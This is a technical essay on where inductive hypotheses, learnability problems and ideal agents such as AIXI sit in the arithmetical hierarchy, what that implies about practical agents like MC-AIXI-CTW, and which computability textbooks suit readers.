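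The Borel hierarchy allows any such condition, even an uncomputable one. If we require the condition to be computable, we get the arithmetical hierarchy for sets of streams.

### Three hypotheses about ravens

Let d(*n*) be 1 if the *n*th raven is black and 0 if it is white.

"All ravens are black" means ∀*n* d(*n*) = 1, which is Π1. A method can refute it with certainty by waiting for a white raven. No method can verify it with certainty, because if the method outputs 1 after some number of black ravens, the next raven may be white. Kelly and Schulte attribute this argument to the ancient skeptic Sextus Empiricus. A method can still decide the hypothesis in the limit by outputting 1 until a white raven appears and 0 from then on.

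The hypothesis "only finitely many ravens are not black" means ∃*m* ∀*n* > *m* d(*n*) = 1, where d(*n*) = 1 if the *n*th raven is black, so it is Σ2. A method can verify it in the limit by outputting 1 whenever the latest raven is black and 0 whenever it is white.

Suppose some method could refute this hypothesis in the limit. We show it white ravens until it outputs 0, then black ravens until it outputs something else, and repeat. Each phase ends because the method has to give the right result if the current color continues forever. The resulting stream contains infinitely many white ravens, so the hypothesis is false, but the method never settles on 0.

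Background knowledge can make such a hypothesis easier to decide. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory*, we know in advance that either all but finitely many ravens are black or all but finitely many are white. Each hypothesis is then the negation of the other, and both are Σ2, so the question is decidable in the limit. One method switches its guess only when more than 70% of the ravens observed so far have the other color.

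**"The limiting frequency of black ravens is 1/2"** has three quantifiers. If f(*n*) is the proportion of black ravens among the first *n*, it means

∀*k* ∃*m* ∀*n* ≥ *m* |f(*n*) − 1/2| ≤ 1/*k*,

where *k* and *m* are positive. This is a Π3 definition, and no definition with two quantifiers exists, because no method can verify or refute the hypothesis even in the limit.

To defeat a method that supposedly verifies the hypothesis, we first show it ravens in a repeating pattern, with three black ones in every four. If this continued forever, the hypothesis would be false, so the method must at some point output something other than 1. When it does, we switch to a pattern with a frequency of 5/8, then 9/16 and so on, continuing each one until the method has again output something other than 1 and the overall frequency is close to that of the pattern. The overall frequency tends to 1/2, so the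 hypothesis is true, but the method never settles on 1.

We can defeat a method that supposedly refutes the hypothesis that the frequency of black ravens converges to 1/2. We alternate black and white ravens until the method outputs something other than 0, then show only black ravens until their overall frequency exceeds 3/4, and repeat both steps forever. The frequency never converges to 1/2, yet the method never settles on 0.

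Statistical assumptions also lower the level. *The Topology of Statistical Inquiry* (Genin 2018) develops a parallel hierarchy for methods that may err with a small probability. If we assume that a coin has a fixed bias and that its tosses are independent, a method can verify in this sense that the coin is not fair, but not that it is exactly fair. "The coin is fair" is therefore Π1 in the statistical hierarchy, while the claim about frequencies in arbitrary streams is Π3.

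### Why verifiability in the limit is Σ2

Suppose a method A verifies a hypothesis in the limit. The hypothesis is then true of a stream exactly if

∃*m* ∀*n* ≥ *m* (A outputs 1 after the first *n* observations).

The condition in brackets depends only on a finite beginning of the stream, so this is a Σ2 definition.

Conversely, suppose a hypothesis has a Σ2 definition ∃*m* ∀*n* R(*m*, *n*), where R(*m*, *n*) depends only on the first *n* observations. A method can test the values of *m* in order, starting with 0. At each stage, it checks R(*m*, *n*) for the current *m* and every *n* up to the number of observations so far. If R(*m*, *n*) holds for every such *n*, the method outputs 1. Otherwise, it outputs 0 and moves on to *m* + 1.

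If the hypothesis is true, let *m\** be the smallest *m* for which R(*m*, *n*) always holds. Every smaller value eventually fails, so the method reaches *m\**, stays there and outputs 1 forever. If the hypothesis is false, every value of *m* eventually fails, so the method outputs 0 infinitely often.

The first half of the proof gives a computable condition if A is computable, and the second half gives a computable method if R is computable. So the same proof shows that ideal methods can verify in the limit exactly the Borel Σ2 hypotheses, and that computable methods can verify in the limit exactly the arithmetical Σ2 hypotheses.

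We can further rank the hypotheses decidable in the limit by counting changes of verdict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies this to a puzzle by Nelson Goodman. Suppose emeralds are either all green, or green up to some unknown point and blue afterwards. A learner who guesses "all green" until a blue emerald appears changes the guess at most once. A learner who sees one green emerald and guesses that emeralds will turn blue after the third may need two changes, first to "all green" and then to a later turning point.

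### A problem that only an ideal learner can solve

The arguments about ravens rule out every method, because they depend only on which possibilities finite data leave open. A computable method may also be unable to compute what a hypothesis predicts.

The *n*th bit of the binary stream h is 1 if program *n* halts on input 0, and 0 if it doesn't. The hypothesis that the data stream is h is closed, and an ideal method can refute it with certainty by comparing each bit with the correct one. A theorem of Kelly and Schulte about all uncomputable binary streams implies that no computable method can verify this hypothesis, even in the limit.

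Suppose a computable method A verified it in the limit. Then, on the stream h, A outputs 1 at every stage after some stage *s*. We write a program that has the first *s* bits of h built in and examines all their finite extensions. An extension survives if A, while reading it, outputs 1 at every stage after *s*.

If every finite beginning of some stream survives, A settles on 1 on that stream, so the stream must be h. By Kőnig's lemma, for each *n* there is a finite length at which all surviving beginnings have the same *n*th bit as h. The program can compute that bit by searching for a length at which all surviving beginnings agree on it. It would then solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

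This hypothesis is arithmetical Π2, so a computable method can refute it in the limit. Its Borel level is only Π1, because the Borel hierarchy does not measure how hard it is to compute the right bits.

Kőnig's lemma applies because there are only two possible observations at each stage. With infinitely many, a computer may be able to refute a theory with certainty even though it cannot compute the theory's predictions. Suppose a theory predicts that the *n*th observation is 0 if program *n* never halts, and otherwise the number of the step at which it halts. A computer can check any positive number by running the program for that many steps. If the observation is 0, the computer keeps running the program and rejects the theory if the program halts. The computer eventually rejects the theory if any observation is wrong, and never rejects it otherwise.

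Kelly and Schulte use a similar idea to construct a hypothesis whose predictions are not on any level of the arithmetical hierarchy. A computer can still refute the hypothesis with certainty, but it may do so long after the data have contradicted it. A Bayesian reasoner has to give a hypothesis probability 0 as soon as the data contradict it. If a method could always reject this hypothesis that quickly, without ever rejecting the stream the hypothesis predicts, we could use the method to compute each prediction by trying possible observations until it accepted one. Since the predictions are not on any arithmetical level, no method on any of those levels can do this.

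### How hard is it to tell whether a class is learnable?

Deciding whether a family of languages is learnable also has a level in the arithmetical hierarchy. Suppose a program describes the family by listing pairs, each made up of a language's number and one of its members. *Learning Theory in the Arithmetic Hierarchy* (Beros, 2013) shows that deciding whether some computable learner can identify the family is complete for the level shown.

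| What the learner must do | Level |
|---|---|
| Make a single guess, which must be correct | Σ3 |
| Settle on one correct program (Gold's standard) | Σ4 |
| Settle on one program that is wrong about at most finitely many numbers | Σ5 |
| Output only correct programs from some point on, but not necessarily the same one | Σ5 |

The upper bound for Gold's standard shows where the quantifiers come from. By a theorem of Lenore and Manuel Blum, we need to consider only computable lists of each language, so we can quantify over programs for these lists. The family is learnable if *there is* a learner such that, *for every* language in the family and every computable list of it, two conditions hold:

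- The guesses settle, which is a Σ2 condition.
- Any guess that the learner never abandons is correct, which is a Π2 condition, because checking that two programs list the same set takes two quantifiers.

Together these conditions are Δ3. Adding "for every" gives Π3, and adding "there is a learner" gives Σ4. If the final guess may contain finitely many errors, checking it is Σ3 instead of Π2, which raises the total to Σ5.

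An example from Beros shows why it matters whether the learner must settle on one program. For each *x*, the family contains the set of all numbers from *x* upward and the interval from *x* to *x* + *k*, where *k* is the number of inputs on which program *x* halts. If program *x* halts on infinitely many inputs, the two sets are the same.

A computer can take *x* to be the smallest number it has seen and count the inputs on which program *x* has halted so far. If that count is at least the difference between the largest and smallest numbers seen, it guesses the interval. Otherwise, it guesses the infinite set. (Beros's printed rule is slightly different and fails for some finite intervals.) If the program halts on infinitely many inputs, the guesses may alternate forever between two programs, but both are correct.

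No computable learner can settle on one program for every set in this family. If one could, there would be a finite list σ of numbers from *x* on after which its guess stays fixed as long as only such numbers follow. Another program could find such a list in the limit by discarding each candidate when it sees the guess change. The final guess must be a program for the infinite set, so if the interval contained all of σ but was finite, the learner would get the interval wrong. Program *x* therefore halts on infinitely many inputs if and only if it halts on enough of them for the interval to contain σ. We could then decide in the limit whether a program halts on infinitely many inputs, which no guesser can do. An ideal learner can succeed because it can use the value of *k*.

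Calvert (2014), in *PAC Learning, VC Dimension, and the Arithmetic Hierarchy*, studies PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, a standard from machine learning that Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. The learner receives random examples, each labeled as belonging or not belonging to an unknown concept. It must find a concept that is probably nearly right, whatever the distribution of the examples.

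Under mild conditions, a class of concepts is PAC learnable if and only if its VC dimension is finite. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of points from which concepts in the class can pick out every subset, and it is infinite if there is no largest such set. Half-planes have VC dimension 3, because a straight line can separate the corners of a triangle in every way but cannot do this for any set of four points.

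Calvert considers concepts that are closed sets of binary streams with computable descriptions, for which PAC learnability is Σ3-complete. Infinite VC dimension means that for every *d*, there are *d* points and 2ᵈ concepts that pick out all their subsets. We can express this by naming the concepts and a finite beginning of each point. A machine can confirm that no stream with that beginning belongs to the concepts that should exclude the point. It can also refute the claim that the remaining concepts share a point with that beginning, if it is false. The existence of suitable points for a given *d* is therefore Σ2, so infinite VC dimension is Π3 and finite is Σ3.

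The classification covers only programs that describe a class of the right kind, because recognizing such programs is itself a hard problem. It also doesn't determine when a *computable* learner exists, a separate problem that *On characterizations of learnability with computable learners* (2022) investigates.

In July 2026 Cipriani and colleagues ranked standards of success. In their framework, the final guess only has to be equivalent to the true language under a chosen equivalence relation. One relation is more permissive than another if it makes learnable every family that the other does, and at least one more. Allowing finitely many errors is more permissive than requiring an exact answer, but several other natural relations are incomparable.

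One of their results again separates ideal from computable learners. Let K be the halting problem, encoded as a set of numbers. The learner has to guess whether a language is contained in K. An ideal learner can succeed on every nonempty language by guessing "contained" until it sees a number outside K.

No computable learner can do this. When the language is K itself, there is a finite list σ of members of K after which the learner's guess stays fixed as long as only members of K follow. If σ is instead followed by a number outside K, repeated forever, the guess must eventually change. A computer could therefore confirm that a number is outside K by waiting for this change, which would make the halting problem solvable.

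### How this differs from Solomonoff's guarantee

Gold's learner must eventually settle on one exactly correct explanation, but it may make any finite number of errors first. Even for the class of finite sets, no fixed number of changes of explanation is enough. Solomonoff's guarantee bounds the total prediction error in terms of the length of the shortest program for the source, but the predictor never has to select a single explanation.

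Two approaches that both succeed can still differ greatly in how many errors they make. Suppose a 100-bit program generates the data. An ideal learner could list all programs in order of length and always predict with the first one that fits the data so far. It might make almost 2¹⁰⁰ wrong predictions, one for each shorter program it rejects. Predictions from Solomonoff's prior favor the wrong symbol at most 100 times on the same data. Neither bound limits how late the last serious error can occur.

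The two guarantees also cover different streams. Identification in the limit must succeed on every stream the problem allows. For random data, Solomonoff's predictions converge to the true probabilities with probability 1, so they may still fail to converge on some streams. Sterkenburg notes that for any two versions of the predictor, there are sequences on which their predictions do not converge to each other.

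A learner can predict well without identifying the exact process that generates its data. For example, if a coin has a computable bias, the proportion of heads approaches that bias with probability 1, so a computer can estimate it ever more accurately. But Bienvenu, Figueira and colleagues prove in *Algorithmic identification of probabilities is hard* that no computable learner can settle on a program for the exact bias of every such coin. An ideal learner can do so with probability 1 by listing all computable biases and choosing the first that is close enough to the observed frequency, with a tolerance that shrinks slowly as the number of tosses grows.

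Computability also affects how confident a predictor can become. Belot's *Mechanical Turkeys* considers computable learners that predict binary streams. If some computable learner can eventually predict every stream in a class correctly, so can a computable Bayesian learner, but its confidence in those correct predictions does not in general approach certainty. An ideal Bayesian learner that gives positive probability to each of countably many possible streams does become arbitrarily confident.

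## Does a place in the hierarchy say whether an agent is practical?

The arithmetical hierarchy measures what a machine could work out with unlimited time and memory, so a calculation that takes a second and one that takes longer than the age of the universe are both computable. An agent's level alone therefore doesn't show whether the agent is practical, but researchers often draw practical conclusions from it.

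### Must an ideal be limit computable?

In 2015 Leike and Hutter wrote that any ideal for a "perfect agent" must be limit computable, and that a model that isn't would be "useless to guide practical research".

Their reason is that only a limit computable agent has an anytime algorithm, which we can stop at any time for a preliminary answer. For any other agent and any program, there is some history after which the program never settles on the agent's action, however much computing power we add.

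But a problem's level depends on its hardest inputs, which may be rare. For example, we can change the set of even numbers so that each power of ten, 10ᵉ, belongs to it exactly when program *e* halts on every input. The resulting set is Π2-hard, so it is not limit computable. Yet a program that only checks whether a number is even is wrong about at most ten of the numbers up to a billion.

Planning is a more realistic example. In a partially observable Markov decision process, an agent sees only part of its environment's state. Leike and Hutter note that planning in such processes is undecidable in general. In *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009) tested an agent on several well-known processes of this kind and pointed out that finding an optimal policy for each is not difficult if one knows the full model.

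A policy may also have a high level only because of how it breaks exact ties. Suppose two actions always have the same value, and after *n* steps an agent takes the first if program *n* halts on every input and the second otherwise. This policy is optimal but not limit computable. Always taking the first action is also optimal, and that policy is computable.

The abstract of Leike and Hutter's 2017 preprint does not account for this possibility. It states that AIXI is not limit computable, "thus it cannot be approximated using finite computation". The next sentence reports limit computable policies that come within ε of the optimal value, and these approximate AIXI in the sense that matters for earning reward. Under the iterative value, even these policies do not exist for some universal machines, but showing this takes a separate proof.

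An ideal can also guide research even if no algorithm converges to it. Veness and colleagues compare AIXI to the minimax principle in decision theory, which defines the best behavior when computation is unlimited. They designed their agent from AIXI's formula several years before Leike and Hutter placed AIXI in the hierarchy. Leike and Hutter cite that agent as an impressive application. Their demand is reasonable for an ideal that an algorithm is supposed to approach, provided it concerns ε-optimal policies, but it is too strong as a condition for guiding research.

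### Approximations without an error bound

The opposite mistake is to treat limit computability as a guarantee about what real computers can do. *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020) states that Solomonoff's prior M is limit computable and that algorithms "can approximate it". Wyeth and colleagues' abstract states that their solution to the grain of truth problem can be "computationally approximated arbitrarily closely". Both statements are true, but Wyeth and colleagues' own definition specifies that the precision reached at any point is unknown.

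There may also be no computable bound on the wait for a correct answer. Let T(*n*) be the longest time that any halting program of *n* bits runs. A computable function that was at least as large as T at every length would let us solve the halting problem, so none exists. If a computable function were smaller than T at only finitely many lengths, we could raise its values there and get such a bound. Every computable function is therefore smaller than T at infinitely many lengths.

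An agent's best action can depend on whether a program halts, as in the environment that makes ε-optimal AIXI Σ1-hard. If the program eventually halts, an algorithm that approximates the agent favors the wrong action until then. Any computable estimate of this delay is too short for some programs that halt.

*Learning Universal Predictors* (Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues, 2024) emphasizes how few errors Solomonoff induction makes while learning, but a bound on errors does not limit the computing time each prediction takes.

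### Computable but out of reach

AIXI*tl*, Hutter's computable variant of AIXI, shows that a computable agent can still be impractical. To choose each action, it runs every program of up to *l* bits for up to *t* steps and follows the recommendation of the program with the highest provable lower bound on its value. There are about 2ˡ programs, so each action takes time of order *t* · 2ˡ.

Suppose *l* is 100 bits, about as much as 12 letters of text, and *t* is 1,000 steps. Each action then takes about 10³³ steps. A computer performing 10¹⁸ steps per second would need about 40 million years to choose one action, and ten more bits would multiply the time by about a thousand.

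Every finite part of any problem is computable, because some program contains a table of the answers. This includes the halting problem for all programs of exactly 1,000 bits, which even a short program could solve. If we knew how many of these programs halt, a number of about 1,000 bits, we could run them all in parallel until that many had halted. The rest would then run forever. But we have no general method for finding the number, and we would have to run the slowest halting program for all T(1,000) of its steps.

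### What a level depends on

An agent's level in the hierarchy depends on the details of its definition. For AIXI with an infinite horizon, the upper bound is Δ4 for an exactly optimal policy under the iterative value, and Δ2 for an ε-optimal policy under the recursive value. The bounds also depend on whether the programs for environments approximate the probability of the whole sequence of percepts or only that of the next one.

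The choice of universal machine also matters. *Realism about the external world* (2026) describes the usual view in algorithmic information theory that this choice is largely insignificant. The priors of any two universal machines differ by at most a constant factor, and the paper states that the field's theorems hold for every machine. Most of Leike and Hutter's lower bounds for AIXI are exceptions, because they hold only for machines built for the proof.

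A constant factor between two priors can change which action is best. Suppose action α is right in one environment and β in another. One prior gives these environments probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, and a second prior gives them 0.2 and 0.8. The priors differ by at most a factor of 4, but α is best under the first and β under the second. For priors defined by universal machines, the factor can be far larger. If one machine needs 100 extra bits to imitate another, the bound on the factor is 2¹⁰⁰.

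### An agent built from AIXI's formula

Veness and colleagues published their agent, MC-AIXI-CTW, in a journal in 2011. They replaced both the part of AIXI's formula that predicts percepts and the part that plans actions.

The agent predicts with a mixture of prediction suffix trees instead of a mixture of all programs. Each tree predicts the next bit from the most recent bits, and it can look further back in some cases than in others. There are 458,330 tree shapes at most five bits deep, and the agent used depth limits from 32 to 96. An algorithm called context tree weighting computes the mixture over all trees within the depth limit exactly, giving more weight to smaller trees. The time it takes to process a new bit grows only in proportion to the depth limit.

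AIXI plans by comparing all possible futures up to its horizon. In a small grid world with four actions and two possible percepts, a 12-step horizon gives 8¹², or about 69 billion, futures. MC-AIXI-CTW instead uses Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates a sample of futures and gradually concentrates on the more promising actions. In the grid world, 500 simulations were enough for nearly optimal play.

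The agent came close to optimal play in eight small tasks and did at least as well as two earlier learning agents. The table shows what it needed in four of these tasks.

| Task | Main difficulty | Steps of experience | Search time per action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 grid | Observations never reveal the agent's position | 25,000 | 0.3 seconds |
| Extended Tiger | The agent must listen while seated, then stand up, then choose a door | 50,000 | 12.6 seconds |
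| Tic-tac-toe | There are 19,683 possible observations | 500,000 | 4.1 seconds |
| Kuhn poker | The opponent's card is hidden | 5,000,000 | 0.1 seconds |

In Extended Tiger, the agent earned an average reward of 3.97 per step with the tree search, but −0.97 with a simpler method that estimates each action's value from random continuations.

The largest test was a version of Pacman with about 10⁶⁰ states, in which the agent saw only its immediate surroundings. It learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts, but not to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill.

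In *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011), Rathmanner and Hutter call MC-AIXI-CTW "an efficient approximation of AIXI". That description is too generous, because more simulations bring the agent closer to the best plan under its suffix trees and short horizon, not under AIXI's universal mixture. Consider a sequence in which each 1 comes after a longer run of 0s than the last. A short program prints it, so a predictor using Solomonoff's prior learns to predict it. But once the runs are longer than 96 bits, a tree with a depth limit of 96 doesn't cover enough of the sequence to determine the current position in a run.

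Veness and colleagues acknowledge that their agent could not realistically handle real images or sound. It also needs to take occasional random actions, because it usually plans too few steps ahead to account for the benefits of exploration.

This design takes its formula from AIXI and uses nothing from the hierarchy. The agent became practical because context tree weighting efficiently handles a much smaller class of models.

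AIQI, the agent in Kim and Lee's *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026), avoids the search by predicting the total reward that will follow each action, without first predicting the percepts. It usually takes the action with the highest prediction and sometimes a random one. Kim and Lee prove that AIQI can come within any chosen ε of optimal in the long run if its class of predictors contains the true distribution of its own future rewards. A reflective oracle provides such a class, so computability theory contributes to the theorem.

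The program that Kim and Lee tested uses suffix trees instead, which are not guaranteed to meet the theorem's condition. With limited computing time, the program did better than MC-AIXI-CTW at rock-paper-scissors against a biased opponent, at Kuhn poker and in the 4×4 grid. To keep the running time manageable, Kim and Lee had reduced MC-AIXI-CTW's simulations in the grid from 500 to 40. They note that MC-AIXI-CTW can play optimally with orders of magnitude more computation.

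### Networks trained on random programs

Grau-Moya and colleagues tried to train neural networks to predict like Solomonoff induction. They ran random programs on a universal machine and trained networks to predict the programs' output one symbol at a time. The training minimized logarithmic loss, which is lowest on average when the predictions equal the true conditional probabilities. A perfectly trained network would therefore match the predictions of a Bayesian mixture over the programs.

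Some random programs run forever, so the researchers limited program length, running time and output length. The limited programs define a computable prior that never exceeds M and rises to M as the limits grow. This is the same kind of approximation that shows M to be lower semicomputable, so here a fact about M's level does bear on the method. It ensures that larger limits bring the prior closer to M, but not how quickly. (The predictions of a network sum to 1, so the actual target is a normalized version of this prior, whose values can also fall as the limits grow.)

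Even with fixed limits, the argument that the networks converge assumes that they can represent the target and that training finds the right weights. Grau-Moya and colleagues call these assumptions unrealistic and rely on experiments to show what happens in practice.

Larger networks predicted better. Large Transformers, the type of network used in most current language models, also transferred what they had learned from the random programs to other prediction tasks. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained networks on data from random suffix trees up to 24 levels deep. The largest networks matched context tree weighting, which is optimal for such data.

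Most random programs produce uninteresting output. Sampling from a different distribution raised the yield of interesting programs by a factor of 137. The researchers prove that, under mild conditions, the resulting prior is still universal.

A trained network is a computable predictor, so by Putnam's argument there is a computable sequence that the network never learns to predict. This doesn't show that the network predicts badly on the data people care about.

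Researchers disagree about whether ordinary language models also approximate Solomonoff induction. *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) argues that they do and treats a language model as one specific Turing machine. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) rejects this view. A language model and a program that always gives every symbol the same probability are both computable, so the hierarchy doesn't distinguish them and can't settle the dispute.

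*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) suggests that it is more informative to ask how far successful network designs have a nearly universal bias before they see any data. Being able to approximate any function doesn't explain the networks' success, since even histograms can do that.

### An upper bound on machine intelligence

*From AGI to ASI* treats AIXI as the endpoint of a scale of machine intelligence that runs from human-level systems to superintelligence. This use of AIXI does not depend on its level in the hierarchy, because AIXI has the highest possible score by definition, whether or not any program converges to it. The paper compares the theory to thermodynamics, which does not directly provide an engine design.

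The bound applies to an average over all computable environments, so a specialized system may beat AIXI on a particular benchmark. AIXI is also a learning algorithm, so for a fair comparison with a trained model, AIXI should first receive the same training data.

According to the paper, increasingly powerful systems can approximate AIXI only "from below". An agent's choice of action has no lower bounds like those of Solomonoff's prior, so the phrase makes more sense if it refers to agents whose intelligence scores rise towards AIXI's. These scores are not computable either, and the paper notes that brute-force methods would need very rapidly growing resources to make linear improvements.

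Sterkenburg questions whether Solomonoff induction can be an ideal for machine learning. A basic lesson of that field is that every learning algorithm needs restrictive assumptions, which help in some circumstances and cause failure in others. Considering only computable environments is itself an assumption. *From AGI to ASI* justifies it with the widely held conjecture that a Turing machine can simulate every physical process with finite resources, but Sterkenburg finds it hard to evaluate the claim that nature is computable.

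*From AGI to ASI* also acknowledges that average performance over all computable worlds may be the wrong measure for systems that have to be useful in ours. One could restrict the class of environments, but this would require further assumptions. One could also choose a universal machine that favors more relevant environments, but then the choice of machine would matter a great deal. Kim and Lee still consider AIXI a useful theoretical model of powerful goal-driven AI, though *From AGI to ASI* notes that the theory has not been the main driver of modern AI.

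## How much computability theory does a reader need, and where can it be learned?

A reader needs roughly one undergraduate course in computability theory to follow the proofs about ideal agents. The proofs about the exact strength of reflective oracles also require some theory of infinite trees, which most first courses omit. A reader who only wants to understand the results needs much less, mainly the definitions of the hierarchy's levels and of an oracle machine.

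### What each proof uses

The table lists the concepts behind the main results, next to the question under which each result appears.

| Question | Result | Concepts in the proof |
|---|---|---|
| What do the levels of uncomputability measure? | Post's theorem | Quantifiers, oracle machines |
| What can a machine decide if it may change its mind? | The limit lemma | Halting oracle, simulation in stages |
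| What does it mean to compute a probability from below or in the limit? | Lower semicomputable measures are estimable | Converging bounds |
| Why can Solomonoff's prior be approximated only from below? | M has computable lower bounds but is not estimable | Running programs in parallel, universal machines, diagonal arguments |
| Where does AIXI sit in the arithmetical hierarchy? | Upper and lower bounds for AIXI | Quantifier counting, reductions |
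| Which ideal agents can be computed in the limit? | ε-optimal AIXI is limit computable | Limit lemma, convergent sums |
| How does a reflective oracle let an agent reason about agents like itself? | The liar machine, Nash equilibria | Recursion theorem, fixed-point theorem |
| How uncomputable is a reflective oracle? | Some reflective oracle is limit computable | Finitely branching trees |
| How uncomputable is a reflective oracle? | The exact strength of reflective oracles | Π1 classes, low basis theorem |
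| What do reflective oracles achieve for learning agents in games? | A large class with a grain of truth | Recursion theorem, lower semicomputable functions |
| How are inductive problems themselves ranked by complexity? | The levels of hypotheses | Borel sets, diagonal arguments |

Here, a Π1 class is the set of all infinite paths through a computable tree of 0s and 1s. According to *The reverse mathematics of Ramsey-type theorems* (2016), Douglas Cenzer considers the low basis theorem perhaps the most cited result about these classes.

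The search for a limit computable reflective oracle works because there are only finitely many candidates at each level of the tree. Simpson proves that a machine with a halting oracle can compute a path through any infinite computable tree of 0s and 1s. This can fail if a node may have infinitely many branches. For every *n*, some computable tree of that kind has a single infinite path, which is exactly as hard to compute as the *n*th jump.

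Readers can skip most of an advanced course. The largest topic they can skip is the priority method, which the proofs in the table do not use. Friedberg and Muchnik used it to construct sets strictly between the computable sets and the halting problem. A priority argument is a single construction that must meet infinitely many requirements, in which work on more important requirements can undo earlier work on less important ones.

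Readers also do not need most of degree theory, which studies how the Turing degrees are ordered. In Simpson's notes, they can skip the section on genericity and nearly everything after the first fourteen sections. In a computer science textbook, they can skip finite automata, grammars and the theory of efficient computation.

Two subjects outside logic are harder to avoid, and the first is measure theory. A reader needs to know how the probabilities of finite strings determine a measure on infinite sequences, and what "with probability 1" means. Many convergence proofs also use martingales, which are sequences of random quantities whose expected next value always equals the current value. A martingale that never falls below 0 converges with probability 1, which is a standard way to prove that a Bayesian learner's beliefs converge.

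The other subject is reinforcement learning, because the proofs use policies, discounting and value functions. Leike points out that most of the field assumes a Markov decision process, in which the next percept depends only on the latest percept and action. In AIXI's environments, the next percept may depend on the whole history, so a reader can skip the standard learning algorithms and their convergence theorems.

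### Does the theory repay study?

Some people who work on ideal agents expect little computability theory from newcomers. A job advertisement from AIXI Labs, a London non-profit whose core team of three includes Wyeth and Hutter, lists computability theory only as a preferred qualification. The job requires only enough mathematics to learn algorithmic information theory and AIXI quickly. But the work is mostly experiments on language-model agents, so the advertisement is weak evidence about what theoretical work requires.

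Reading lists for agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealized agents, also put little emphasis on computability theory. Vanessa Kosoy maintains *learning theoretic agenda reading list* for people interested in her research programme. It contains no computability textbook, but recommends four chapters of Oded Goldreich's *Computational Complexity* and three of Rick Durrett's *Probability: Theory and Examples*, with Leike's thesis as a bonus. *Work with me on agent foundations*, a call for fellowship applicants, names probability, measure theory, ergodic theory and algorithmic information theory among its main areas. It does not list computability theory separately, though algorithmic information theory is built on it. *A Guide to MIRI's Research*, a reader's list of 19 books on Goodreads, does however include Michael Sipser's standard textbook on computation.

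A reader needs computability theory to check Wyeth and colleagues' solution to the grain of truth problem, because the proofs depend on the recursion theorem and on lower semicomputable functions. They describe the solution as using computability theory "only as a conceptual tool", which is fair to their aim of proving a theorem about games.

A more basic objection is that AIXI may be the wrong thing to study. A commenter on the announcement of AIXI Labs argued that AIXI takes reward as given, while developers of advanced AI use reward as a signal to get the behavior they want. If so, AIXI's level in the arithmetical hierarchy has little bearing on the developers' problem. The series of posts *AIXI Agent foundations* argues instead that the theory of AIXI should be a central paradigm for the field.

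Hutter asks more of students in *Marcus' AI Recommendation Page*. He writes that the main textbook on algorithmic information theory requires a background in computability theory, and that websites and short articles are no substitute for working through textbooks and their exercises. Students also need some computability theory to work on one of his own organization's open questions, which is whether some other limit computable predictor is better than Solomonoff induction. Nobody can investigate that without knowing what "limit computable" means.

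The best evidence that the theory is worth learning is an online post, *the consistent guessing problem is easier than the halting*. Its author, who had worked on reflective oracles, proves that consistent guessing is strictly easier than the halting problem. The proof follows the same outline as the one under "How uncomputable is a reflective oracle?", but it uses infinitely many axioms of propositional logic to describe an oracle machine's runs. If the machine halts with every consistent set of guesses, and only then, the axioms prove that it halts, so a program can confirm this by searching for a proof.

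A commenter then pointed out that the result follows immediately from the low basis theorem. Some consistent set of guesses is low, and a low set cannot solve the halting problem, because its jump would then be as hard as 0″. The commenter also restated the theorem in an easily remembered form: if some oracle makes a given machine run forever, then some low oracle does too.

The author replied that they had not heard of PA degrees, so one can do original work on reflective oracles without knowing this part of the theory. But the theory would have shortened the proof, and it also shows that some reflective oracles are low.

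Basis theorems can also replace longer constructions. Suppose X is an uncomputable set, and we want a path through an infinite computable tree of 0s and 1s that does not compute X. *The reverse mathematics of Ramsey-type theorems* repeats a short argument by Denis Hirschfeldt:

- If X is not Δ2, a low path will do, since a low path computes only Δ2 sets.
- If X is Δ2, we take a "hyperimmune-free" path, meaning that some ordinary computable function eventually exceeds any given function computable from the path. Such a path computes no uncomputable Δ2 set.

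A first course in computability theory is enough for work on Solomonoff's prior and AIXI. Anyone who wants to prove new results about reflective oracles should also spend a few weeks studying trees.

### Which textbook?

Three books suit a first course. Sipser's *Introduction to the Theory of Computation* is written for computer scientists. Nigel Cutland's *Computability* starts from register machines and is more mathematical. Rebecca Weber's *Computability Theory* is a short undergraduate text that continues to the arithmetical hierarchy and the limit lemma.

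Robert Soare's *Turing Computability* is a graduate text with a separate part on trees and Π1 classes. André Nies's *Computability and Randomness* and *Algorithmic Randomness and Complexity*, by Rod Downey and Denis Hirschfeldt, are mainly about random sequences, but both include a fast course in computability. Ming Li and Paul Vitányi's *An Introduction to Kolmogorov Complexity and Its Applications* is the standard reference on Solomonoff's prior. For agents, *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, Quarel and Catt, 2024) covers AIXI, its approximations and multi-agent games.

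| Text | Most useful chapters | Background needed | Missing or brief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sipser, 3rd edition (2013) | 3–6 | Some experience with proofs | Arithmetical hierarchy, limit computability |
| Cutland (1980) | 1–7, 9, 11 | Some experience with proofs | Arithmetical hierarchy, trees |
| Weber (2012) | 3–8 | Some experience with proofs | Basis theorems |
| Soare (2016) | 1–4, 8–10 | Mathematical maturity | Solomonoff's prior, agents |
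| Nies (2009) | 1–3 | A first course in computability | Agents |
| Downey and Hirschfeldt (2010) | 2, 3, 5 | A first course in computability | Agents |
| Li and Vitányi, 4th edition (2019) | 1, 4, 5 | A first course in computability, some probability | Basis theorems, reflective oracles |
| Hutter and colleagues (2024) | 2, 3, 6, 7, 10, 13 | Late undergraduate mathematics | A full course in computability |
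| Simpson's notes (2009) | Sections 1–6, 8–14 | A first course in computability | Proofs of the basic theorems, probabilities |
| Leike's thesis (2016) | 2–4, 6, 7 | Probability, basic computability | Basis theorems |

Weber's book is the best single choice for the proofs about AIXI, because it covers the hierarchy and the limit lemma without assuming an earlier course. Sipser's book is easier to read but stops before those topics. The two books on randomness are useful mainly for one result, that the measure mixture M̄ is not limit computable for any universal machine.

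Simpson's notes are free and reach a full proof of the low basis theorem by page 23. They are not suitable for beginners, because Simpson proves the recursion theorem with the words "As usual" and states Post's theorem without proof. The notes also use the older word "recursive" for "computable".

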